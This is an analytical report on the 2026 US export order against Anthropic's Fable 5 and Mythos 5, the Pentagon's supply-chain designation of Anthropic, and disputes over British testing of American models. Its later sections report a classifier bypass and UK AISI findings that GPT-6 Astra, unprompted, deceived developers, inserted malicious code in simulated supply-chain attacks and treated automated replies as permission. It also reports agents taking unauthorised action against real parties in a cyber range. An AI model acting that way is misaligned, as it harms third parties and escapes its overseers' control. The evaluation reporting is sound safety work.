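It could do that much without the secret. The NSA could write a second, unclassified warning that gives the remedy but leaves out the phrase and the interception, and Tokyo could then pass it on by telephone. This is usually the better course for urgent flaws. But the company would have to interrupt its work because of a warning it could not check, much as Neuberger's hosts had to in 2021, and it might reasonably ask for more evidence first.

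## The American export order on Anthropic's models, June 2026

In May 2026 Japan obtained Anthropic's Claude Mythos with the help of an American cabinet member. But in June the American government barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, with no exception for allies. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### Who had Mythos Preview

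Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting.

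Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to defenders so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. The project began with 11 partners, mostly large American companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of free use.

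Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) records that the US government and its agencies could also use the model. UK AISI had access too, and published an evaluation of the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks that April. Most other allied governments had to wait. They still benefited from repairs to software they shared with other countries, such as browsers, but a ministry without access could not use the model to check software it had written itself, and had to rely on others' assessments of how dangerous the model was.

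Access had begun to widen by early June. After weeks of talks, the EU had an offer of access from Anthropic, as did Japan. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new member organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start. OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, also in limited release, and offered "trusted access" to security specialists whose identity it had verified. Allies could therefore negotiate with two suppliers, but both were under American law.

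### From launch to shutdown in three days

On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was open to anyone, and its safeguards included classifiers that passed requests about hacking, biology or distillation to an older model, Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards against hacking and went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5's classifiers were thus the main barrier between the public and a first-rate hacking tool. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic reported that UK AISI had "made progress towards one" in a short initial test.

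At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. By midnight the company had disabled both models for all customers, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The government did not publish the letter, but an American official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

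The episode began with a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would not confirm this to Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

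### Allies ask for an exemption

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House to restore British access. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* cites a source close to President Trump who told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain. A New York Post report, *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), quotes an unnamed official who called exempting any country, even a G7 member, "completely illogical". Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and neither newspaper printed a formal reply from Washington. The accounts are consistent, however, and Britain received no exemption.

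The official had a point, because if a bypass made the model dangerous, exempting British users would not make it safe, and criminals can open accounts in London. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* also reports that officials thought a general reversal was more likely than a special arrangement for one country.

At the G7 summit in Évian, which opened on 15 June, representatives of several members raised a different idea with Lutnick over dinner. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes a scheme that would give chosen allied countries or companies access to the most advanced American models.

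On 26 June, Lutnick created a list of trusted partners, all of them American organisations, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). His letter, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), dropped the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Access had depended on citizenship on 12 June, but it now depended on the employer, so a British engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5 again while Britain's own cyber agency could not.

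On 30 June the department withdrew the controls altogether. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers of both models.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Anyone | Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
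| 26–30 June | No customers | Listed American organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | Anyone | The same organisations at first, with others to follow |

The last entry in the table matters to allies because Washington kept some informal influence over foreign access after the formal control had ended. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve Glasswing's foreign members, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company was still coordinating with the government about readmitting them. On 6 October Anthropic replaced Glasswing's arrangements with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for, and moved existing members into one of them.

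Anthropic also promised designated parts of the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, threat reports before publication, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to its security commitments. Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The published commitments include no equivalent promise to an allied government, so a Canadian ministry that depends on Fable 5 would have to rely on its American colleagues to pass on a jailbreak warning.

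### The legal theory

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence the general rules don't require. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* cites two legal bases for the letter. One is a section of BIS's regulations, and the other is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets BIS put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

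The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that they need not formally approve a letter of this kind. State and Defense, which manage America's alliances, therefore did not have to approve an order that cut off every ally at once.

Export law distinguishes several kinds of transfer. The right-hand column shows what each would mean for Fable 5 if using the model counted as receiving it.

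| Term | Usual meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending a controlled item out of the United States | A ministry in London queries the model |
| Re-export | Sending the item from one foreign country to another | A company in London passes its access to its Oslo office |
| In-country transfer | Changing the item's user or use within a foreign country | The London company lets a local contractor use its access |
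| Deemed export | Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States | A British engineer at Anthropic in California uses the model |
| Deemed re-export | Giving the technology, in a foreign country, to a national of a third country | A Norwegian employee in London uses the model |

It is hard to say what the user receives. Reddie points out that the weights stay on servers in the United States and only access to what the model can do crosses the border. The user does receive the model's answers, so the department could have tried to control those, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains why this would not justify the June order. Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves, and did not mention answers or identify which answers contained controlled information. The answers also did not exist yet, and BIS has previously taken the position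 that potential access alone is not a "release" of technology.

The bureau could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items. That list already has an entry for model weights, but Reddie notes that BIS does not currently enforce it. Listing the weights would also not have settled the original question, since someone who queries a model in California never receives its weights.

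The government has a respectable argument. The legal category of deemed exports exists because an engineer can take knowledge out of a laboratory without taking an object. If a foreign spy could extract a working attack from Fable 5 by asking questions, it would matter little to the victim that the weights had not moved. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Export specialists who spoke to Reuters were more doubtful, as were Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, whom the Cato Institute quotes. Khawam and Schnabel describe the rules as made for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties", whereas a model produces new answers on demand for people it may not be able to identify.

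Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the government withdrew the order after 18 days, so the legal theory was not tested in a full court case. BIS can therefore threaten to use it again. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the process in the president's executive order of 2 June. Under that order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government now makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. The secrecy also creates a practical problem for allies, because a foreign government can comment on a proposed regulation but may not learn of an is-informed letter until the service stops.

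### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

The order applied by citizenship, so Anthropic had to block a Canadian in Boston but could keep serving an American in London. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. An order to block a country would have been easier to obey, at least roughly, because internet addresses give some idea of where a person is.

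Many people use Anthropic's model only through other companies' products, which connect to it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic may see only which business account sent a request, though the person behind it could be a Dutch customer or an Indian programmer in Texas. A law firm's guide in the National Law Review warns companies that the restriction could reach internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to the model on a foreign employee's behalf. Every business customer would have had to sort its staff and customers by nationality and somehow report the result.

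Even an accurate nationality check would have left many violations. Suppose a service had 100 million users, half American and half foreign, and its check was right 99 per cent of the time for both groups. It would still admit 500,000 foreigners and lock out 500,000 Americans. Anthropic's user base is at least about this size (it spoke of "hundreds of millions of people"), and under export law the company would have had to worry about every foreigner it wrongly admitted. Turning everything off was disruptive, but it was the only response available on a Friday evening that clearly complied.

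The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a port where inspectors can count crates. The June shutdown complicates that argument. A hosted model has a chokepoint because every request passes through servers that the company controls or rents, and Anthropic cut off access within hours. But it could not allow access for some people and not for others. The list of organisations that Lutnick issued on 26 June was workable because it followed customer accounts, which Anthropic could identify. A list of allied ministries would have been workable for the same reason, so the refusal to make one was a policy choice.

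### How serious was the bypass?

The two sides disagreed about the evidence as well as the remedy. Officials believed that Amazon's findings proved a threat to national security. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, thought that the issue was serious but easy to resolve, and that it was up to Anthropic to act next.

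Anthropic replied that the findings were minor. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its faults, which defenders do every day, and had found only a few simple, previously known flaws. When the company tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the single exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model. Kimi's weights are free to download, so there was no realistic way to keep that particular exploit from foreigners.

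These tests are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration did no harm, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because a more skilled attacker might have used it to get something worse, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. UK AISI's partial progress towards a universal jailbreak before launch also suggests that a capable team could break the safeguards. Anthropic expected someone to break them eventually and relied on monitoring to catch the attempt.

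Independent specialists mostly took the company's side. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the controls to go. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order took tools from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind. (Anthropic, for its part, advertised Mythos 5 as better at this work than any other model, which makes the signatories' point harder to accept in full.)

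The government has published little to counter this. Kessler said its assessments of frontier models come from CAISI. Yet Anthropic later reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of safeguards the department had treated as inadequate. Officials may also have had another reason for the order. Feedbagel's *Trump administration blocks allies from accessing Anthropic's advanced AI model Mythos* summarises a Semafor report that the White House acted on suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which runs without Fable 5's filters and so is little affected by a way round them.

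Anthropic fixed the reported bypass by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also interrupts more harmless coding work than before. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, the company began drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks by four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's technique would score near the bottom for added capability. Such a scale would also help allied governments by giving them a published standard to compare an American decision with, although the drafting group, as announced, consists only of companies.

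### What allies lost

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the ban had direct implications for defence, because armed forces now use the most capable models in drones, counter-drone systems and cyber security. Al Carns, a former minister for the armed forces, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and hospitals were piloting. Bruno Retaillau, a French presidential candidate, spoke of a nation that others could unplug "overnight". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the financial crisis of 2008 and warned of the "model risk" in relying on one provider for critical infrastructure.

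The direct damage was probably smaller than these reactions imply. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too short a time for a hospital to become dependent on it, and customers could return to Opus 4.8. The loss fell harder on security teams. Someone searching a power company's software for flaws wants the strongest tool available, since an attacker may be searching the same code. The EU lost the Mythos access it had only just been offered. The order also covered British testers, who had helped to examine Fable 5's safeguards before launch and could not have examined the repair while it was in force. (Their early access to American models came into dispute again that September.)

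Allies were more alarmed by how the order came about. They had no warning, no public reasons and no procedure for appeal, and the American government had shown it could cut off a service everywhere in an evening. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) draws the same lesson for American developers, whose main products the government can suspend with little notice. Changing to another American supplier would not remove the risk. Later in June, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners, reportedly at the US government's request.

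Chatham House argues that cutting off allies also weakens the United States. Restrictions on foreign testing institutes reduce the evidence about what a model can do, and in an AI-enabled financial crisis, the American government would want foreign regulators who understood the technology. Every additional user of Mythos 5 is another possible leak, which Washington can cite in defence of the restrictions, but this is a poor reason to exclude a foreign testing institute that the developer has already trusted with early access.

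### Alignment or coordination

Nine days before the order, Chatham House described two options for "middle powers", countries that influence world affairs but cannot match the United States or China in AI. They can align with the United States or China, or coordinate with each other.

A country that aligns offers an American or Chinese company something it wants, such as public data, energy or favourable treatment, and hopes to get access to the best models or help with infrastructure in return. Alignment makes sense for capability, because the next model comparable to Mythos will probably come from one of those two countries. But Chatham House warned that alignment does not guarantee access in a crisis, and the June order was soon an example. Britain shares intelligence with the United States and tests American models, and had tested this one, but its request reportedly had no chance. A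 contract with Anthropic would not have helped, because a company cannot promise to disobey its own government.

A country that aligned with China could avoid that danger by downloading open-weight Chinese models, which nobody can switch off from abroad. But few American allies would run a Chinese model in a defence ministry.

Chatham House prefers coordination, in which middle powers would do three things. They would strengthen the existing network of AI institutes, whose members include Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, so that they could warn each other and send help across borders. They would bargain as a group with AI companies, because the companies want customers to trust them and want to avoid a system-wide breakdown. They would also prepare emergency diplomatic channels, perhaps through Switzerland, Singapore or Britain.

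These measures would have made the June order easier to manage but would not have prevented it. Members of the network can warn each other about a flaw, but none outside the United States had a model to lend the others in place of Mythos 5. Chatham House acknowledges that the network was not designed for political action, and the United States belongs to it, at least on paper. Bargaining with Anthropic would have achieved little because the company already wanted to serve foreign customers, so the Commerce Department was the useful target. Several G7 members approached Lutnick together, but his first exceptions went to Americans, and the public record does not show whether the G7 members' pressure hastened the general reversal.

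Most allies will probably both seek close ties with Washington and pool what they learn in case those ties fail. Some also want models of their own. Britain has a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers, and private investors have announced a further £1 billion for infrastructure. Before the order, the European Commission had already proposed measures to build up European chips, AI and cloud services, and Canada had promised to give its citizens more choice of AI tools through alliances with similar countries. None of these efforts would quickly produce a substitute for Mythos. A more modest and achievable aim is a domestic model somewhat behind the frontier, which could still keep a hospital or a headquarters working during a shutdown.

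The cheapest precaution is to plan for the sudden loss of an AI model, which does not require building a new one. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer whom Bracy quotes, advises companies to include this in their business continuity plans. A ministry could do the same by testing each important task on a second model from a different country and finding out in advance how much worse the results are.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

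By June 2026 Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the American government. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) recounts. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use it in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The talks failed, the dispute became public in February 2026, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the government normally reserves this label for foreign adversaries and had reportedly never publicly applied it to an American company.

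The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate legal provisions, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, held one designation unlawful. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the government had retaliated against it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

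Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant to the legal test. Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic was considering a further challenge.

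Under the ruling, the Pentagon may for now keep removing Claude from its systems and may forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Chatham House also cites reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries.

The designation governs what the Pentagon buys, so an allied defence ministry is still free to use Claude, but it would feel the effects in joint projects. For example, a British firm might write navigation software for the Royal Navy with Claude's help and then win a subcontract on an American ship. It would have to keep Claude out of the American work. If the two navies wanted to share one program, the firm might have to show which parts Claude had written or redo them. The AUKUS exemption would not help, since it leaves American procurement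 rules unchanged. A cautious firm might drop Claude everywhere, and the Pentagon's decision would then also determine how the firm works for the Royal Navy, which would have had no say in it.

An ally could also easily misread the label "supply-chain risk", which suggests spies or hidden code. The majority was concerned with who controls Claude's behaviour after the sale, and did not need to find that anyone had tampered with the model or that its security was weak. A British minister who wanted Claude for targeting might share that concern, because Anthropic's restrictions could hinder British forces too. Another minister might want those restrictions, and would have no reason to treat the Pentagon's objection as a warning about cyber security.

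## The dispute over British testing of American models, September–October 2026

Two months after the United States lifted its export order on Anthropic's models, the company released Claude Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. UK AISI, which had examined Anthropic's earlier models before their release, did not get this one. The press then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. In October, the press reported that the White House had changed its mind. The White House did not answer reporters' questions about either report.

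### The release of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released the model to approved partners on 1 September. In its announcement, quoted in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), the company said it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, UK AISI missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model for the first time, while similar American organisations did get access. The article draws on the Financial Times, which cited British officials who feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

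Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, confirmed the exclusion that month in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

De Zoete also pointed out that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint quotes him as saying that the institute's relationships with developers let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". This is a fair defence for general hacking ability, since the strongest models of different companies tend to improve together, but tests of Astra would reveal little about faults specific to Mythos 5.1.

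### The request and the reversal

Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models first. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes the report to a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official then confirmed it to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. All three sources were unnamed, but the White House probably did make the request, since sources in both governments agreed. Its wording, its date and how long it was meant to apply remain unknown.

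It is also unclear whether the request explains the exclusion from Mythos 5.1. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied, but the model came out more than three weeks before Politico's report. Anthropic declined to comment.

The British government did not publicly confirm or deny the request, but said UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies. The report came at a bad time for Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in July. He had spent that week at the United Nations arguing that UK AISI should play a leading part in AI safety, and had met President Trump two days earlier.

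On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays the report and adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that Britain regained access after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption may have been longer, since the White House must have made its request before Politico learned of it.

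The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said on the record that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, according to The Indian Express, which adds that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access. Argon is a Google model, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example does not show that either company had resumed sharing. Narayan was confident that talks with the Americans had secured the testing, but he warned that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed".

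### The American case for going first

The senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models and secure its own systems before American partners received them. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers, so whoever has it first can repair their own software before anyone else can use the model to search it for flaws.

The official also said that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, so some such practice existed by the summer. Yet only weeks before the Politico report, UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release, and Bloomberg called the request a change of policy. The two accounts are compatible if American agencies had finished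 with Astra before the British began, but nobody has said so publicly.

An invented timeline illustrates the effect of delaying British access. A developer gives a new model to American agencies on day 0 and to Britain on day 21. With the model, a team needs two days to find a serious flaw in a program, the program's maker needs five more to write a fix, and users take another ten to install it. A country that starts on day 0 is therefore safe on day 17. On day 25, a hostile state obtains an equally good model.

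| Software with the flaw | United States safe | Britain safe | British exposure from day 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in both countries; everyone gets the fix on day 7 | Day 17 | Day 17 | None |
| Used in both countries; Americans get the fix on day 7, everyone else on day 21 | Day 17 | Day 31 | 6 days |
| Used only in Britain | Not affected | Day 38 | 13 days |

American systems are safe on day 17 in both cases that involve them, and giving Britain the model at the start would not have changed that date. Making Britain wait helps the United States only if early British access is dangerous, for example because someone might leak the model. If UK AISI had a 5 per cent chance of a breach in any year (again an invented figure), the chance over 21 days would be about 0.3 per cent.

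The Americans have a better argument for keeping fixes quiet. Once a maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and they may have a working attack within hours, while many users are still installing the fix. A government might reasonably want its power stations to have the fix before the public sees it. This is a reason to keep the flaw secret, but British testers could keep the same secret, and British power stations could get the fix at the same time as American ones.

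Giving the model to UK AISI would not by itself remove the exposure in the last row of the table. The institute's job is to evaluate models. The defenders who search British software for flaws need their own access, which they were also denied when Mythos 5.1 was released.

If the developer put the model on sale on day 28, a three-week wait would cut UK AISI's testing before release from four weeks to one. That would leave time for perhaps one round of attack and repair, whereas the institute's work on OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 took months.

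The length of the wait would depend on how quickly the Americans worked. Their civilian testing body, CAISI, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), it receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Other American agencies can help, but it is odd to make UK AISI wait for a civilian tester with less funding.

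American officials could also have cited an accident at UK AISI, though none of the reports on the White House request gives it as a reason. In the summer of 2026 the institute compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills. Across 122 runs with seven models, it found an incident in which agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later published a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack on outside software. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents in their own tests that year, so the incident is an argument for isolating such tests better in every country.

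### What UK AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's next evaluation examined the same kind of behaviour, testing whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside the limits of its task. The institute ran the tests before OpenAI released the model and published the results on 28 September, four days after the Politico report.

UK AISI gave the model a cyber security exercise. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the testers used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the outside world. When Astra tried to contact a developer or upload code, one of these models invented the response, so no real person or system was involved. UK AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block hacking, to see what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it.

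The testers were looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other organisations rely on to reach them. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Nobody had asked any of the models to carry out an attack. In the simulated tests, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects.

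To check whether the instructions had been too loose, UK AISI rewrote them to say that only certain listed, local systems were within scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Clearer instructions are therefore not a sufficient safeguard.

Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If a ministry requires an agent to ask before taking serious action but answers its requests with a stock message, the agent may go ahead although no official has considered the request.

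The percentages are more relevant to security teams that obtain versions of Astra with fewer restrictions, but they do not predict how often it would misbehave for ordinary customers, who use it with the classifiers on. The evaluation's main weakness, as UK AISI acknowledges, is that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. It might have attacked more freely because it treated nothing as real, or less freely because it treated the situation as a possible test. UK AISI said only that Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

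It also warned that its method, which draws on earlier incidents, could miss failures that no previous model had shown. American agencies may have found the same behaviour on their own. But UK AISI published its results, so any allied government considering Astra can read them.

### An order and a request

Under the June order, Anthropic would have broken the law by serving British testers without a licence, but it could have challenged the order in court. As reported, the September request carried no licence requirement or stated penalty, and the companies were free to refuse. But refusing risked angering the White House, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's story. Both companies had reason to take that risk seriously after what had happened to their models in June.

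A request of this kind can be harder for an ally to deal with than an order. Britain had no published text to examine, no rule for deciding when an American review was complete, and no easy way to tell whether a company was following the White House's wishes or making its own commercial choice. But the White House could drop the request without amending a regulation or admitting to the request, which may have helped the two governments settle the matter quickly.

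Britain had no legal right to access American models. UK AISI receives models under voluntary agreements with developers, and neither the 2024 memorandum nor the suspended 2025 technology agreement guarantees it access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that UK AISI also has no power under British law to compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could change this.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, has since asked for such legislation through an AI bill in the next parliamentary session. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee also wants a regulator separate from UK AISI that could require independent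 checks of a developer's safety claims and delay or prohibit a model's deployment. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that Australia's government announced a similar plan on 10 November, which would require frontier developers operating there to allow independent evaluation.

A British law would not have much force against another order like the one in June. An American company that could not obey both would probably obey Washington and withdraw its model from Britain. But the law could make an informal request from the White House easier to refuse, because the company could reply that it had to submit to British testing if it wanted British customers. With such a law, Britain might get some new models later than other countries.

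### Testing since the reversal

The best public evidence that OpenAI still cooperates with UK AISI dates from 1 December, when the institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models were tested with their safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer could not arrange. It is unclear whether UK AISI received the newer model before its release.

The test used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with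 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The models had some advantages that a real attacker might lack. A configuration error let them reach internal systems from the start, the testers had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and no security team was watching. Britain's NCSC, which had helped review the network's design, cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. In a companion post, it still advised British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. It could do so because another part of the British government had tested the models itself.

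There is less evidence about the other developers. UK AISI's list of publications in late November included no evaluation of Mythos 5.1 or Gemini 4 Argon, although the institute may have tested either model privately. The list did include a July assessment, conducted jointly with CAISI, of the hacking capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Neither institute needed the developer's permission to test Kimi K3, because the developer has published its weights.

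On 30 November Burnham offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries and asked AI companies to work with the institute, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

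## Britain's AI security agreements with Australia, Canada and Norway

In 2026 Britain also made AI security agreements with three allies that do not build the leading frontier models. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Australia in May, renewed a partnership with Canada in October and signed a joint statement with Norway in November. None of the three could have supplied replacements for the American models that UK AISI reportedly lost access to in September. They can offer Britain trained testers, independent checks on its results and warnings from their intelligence services. Norway can also be a partner in military projects.

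### Who agreed to what

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, signed the Australian MoU in Canberra on 25 May with Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science and technology. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* names UK AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute as the partners. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the Australian institute as "currently being established" in its *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the signing.

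Britain and Canada announced their renewed partnership on 13 October, while Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was visiting London. The Cabinet Office published the text as *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published the same text as *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The text names no signatories. UK AISI's partner is the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), which is separate from the American body with the same abbreviation.

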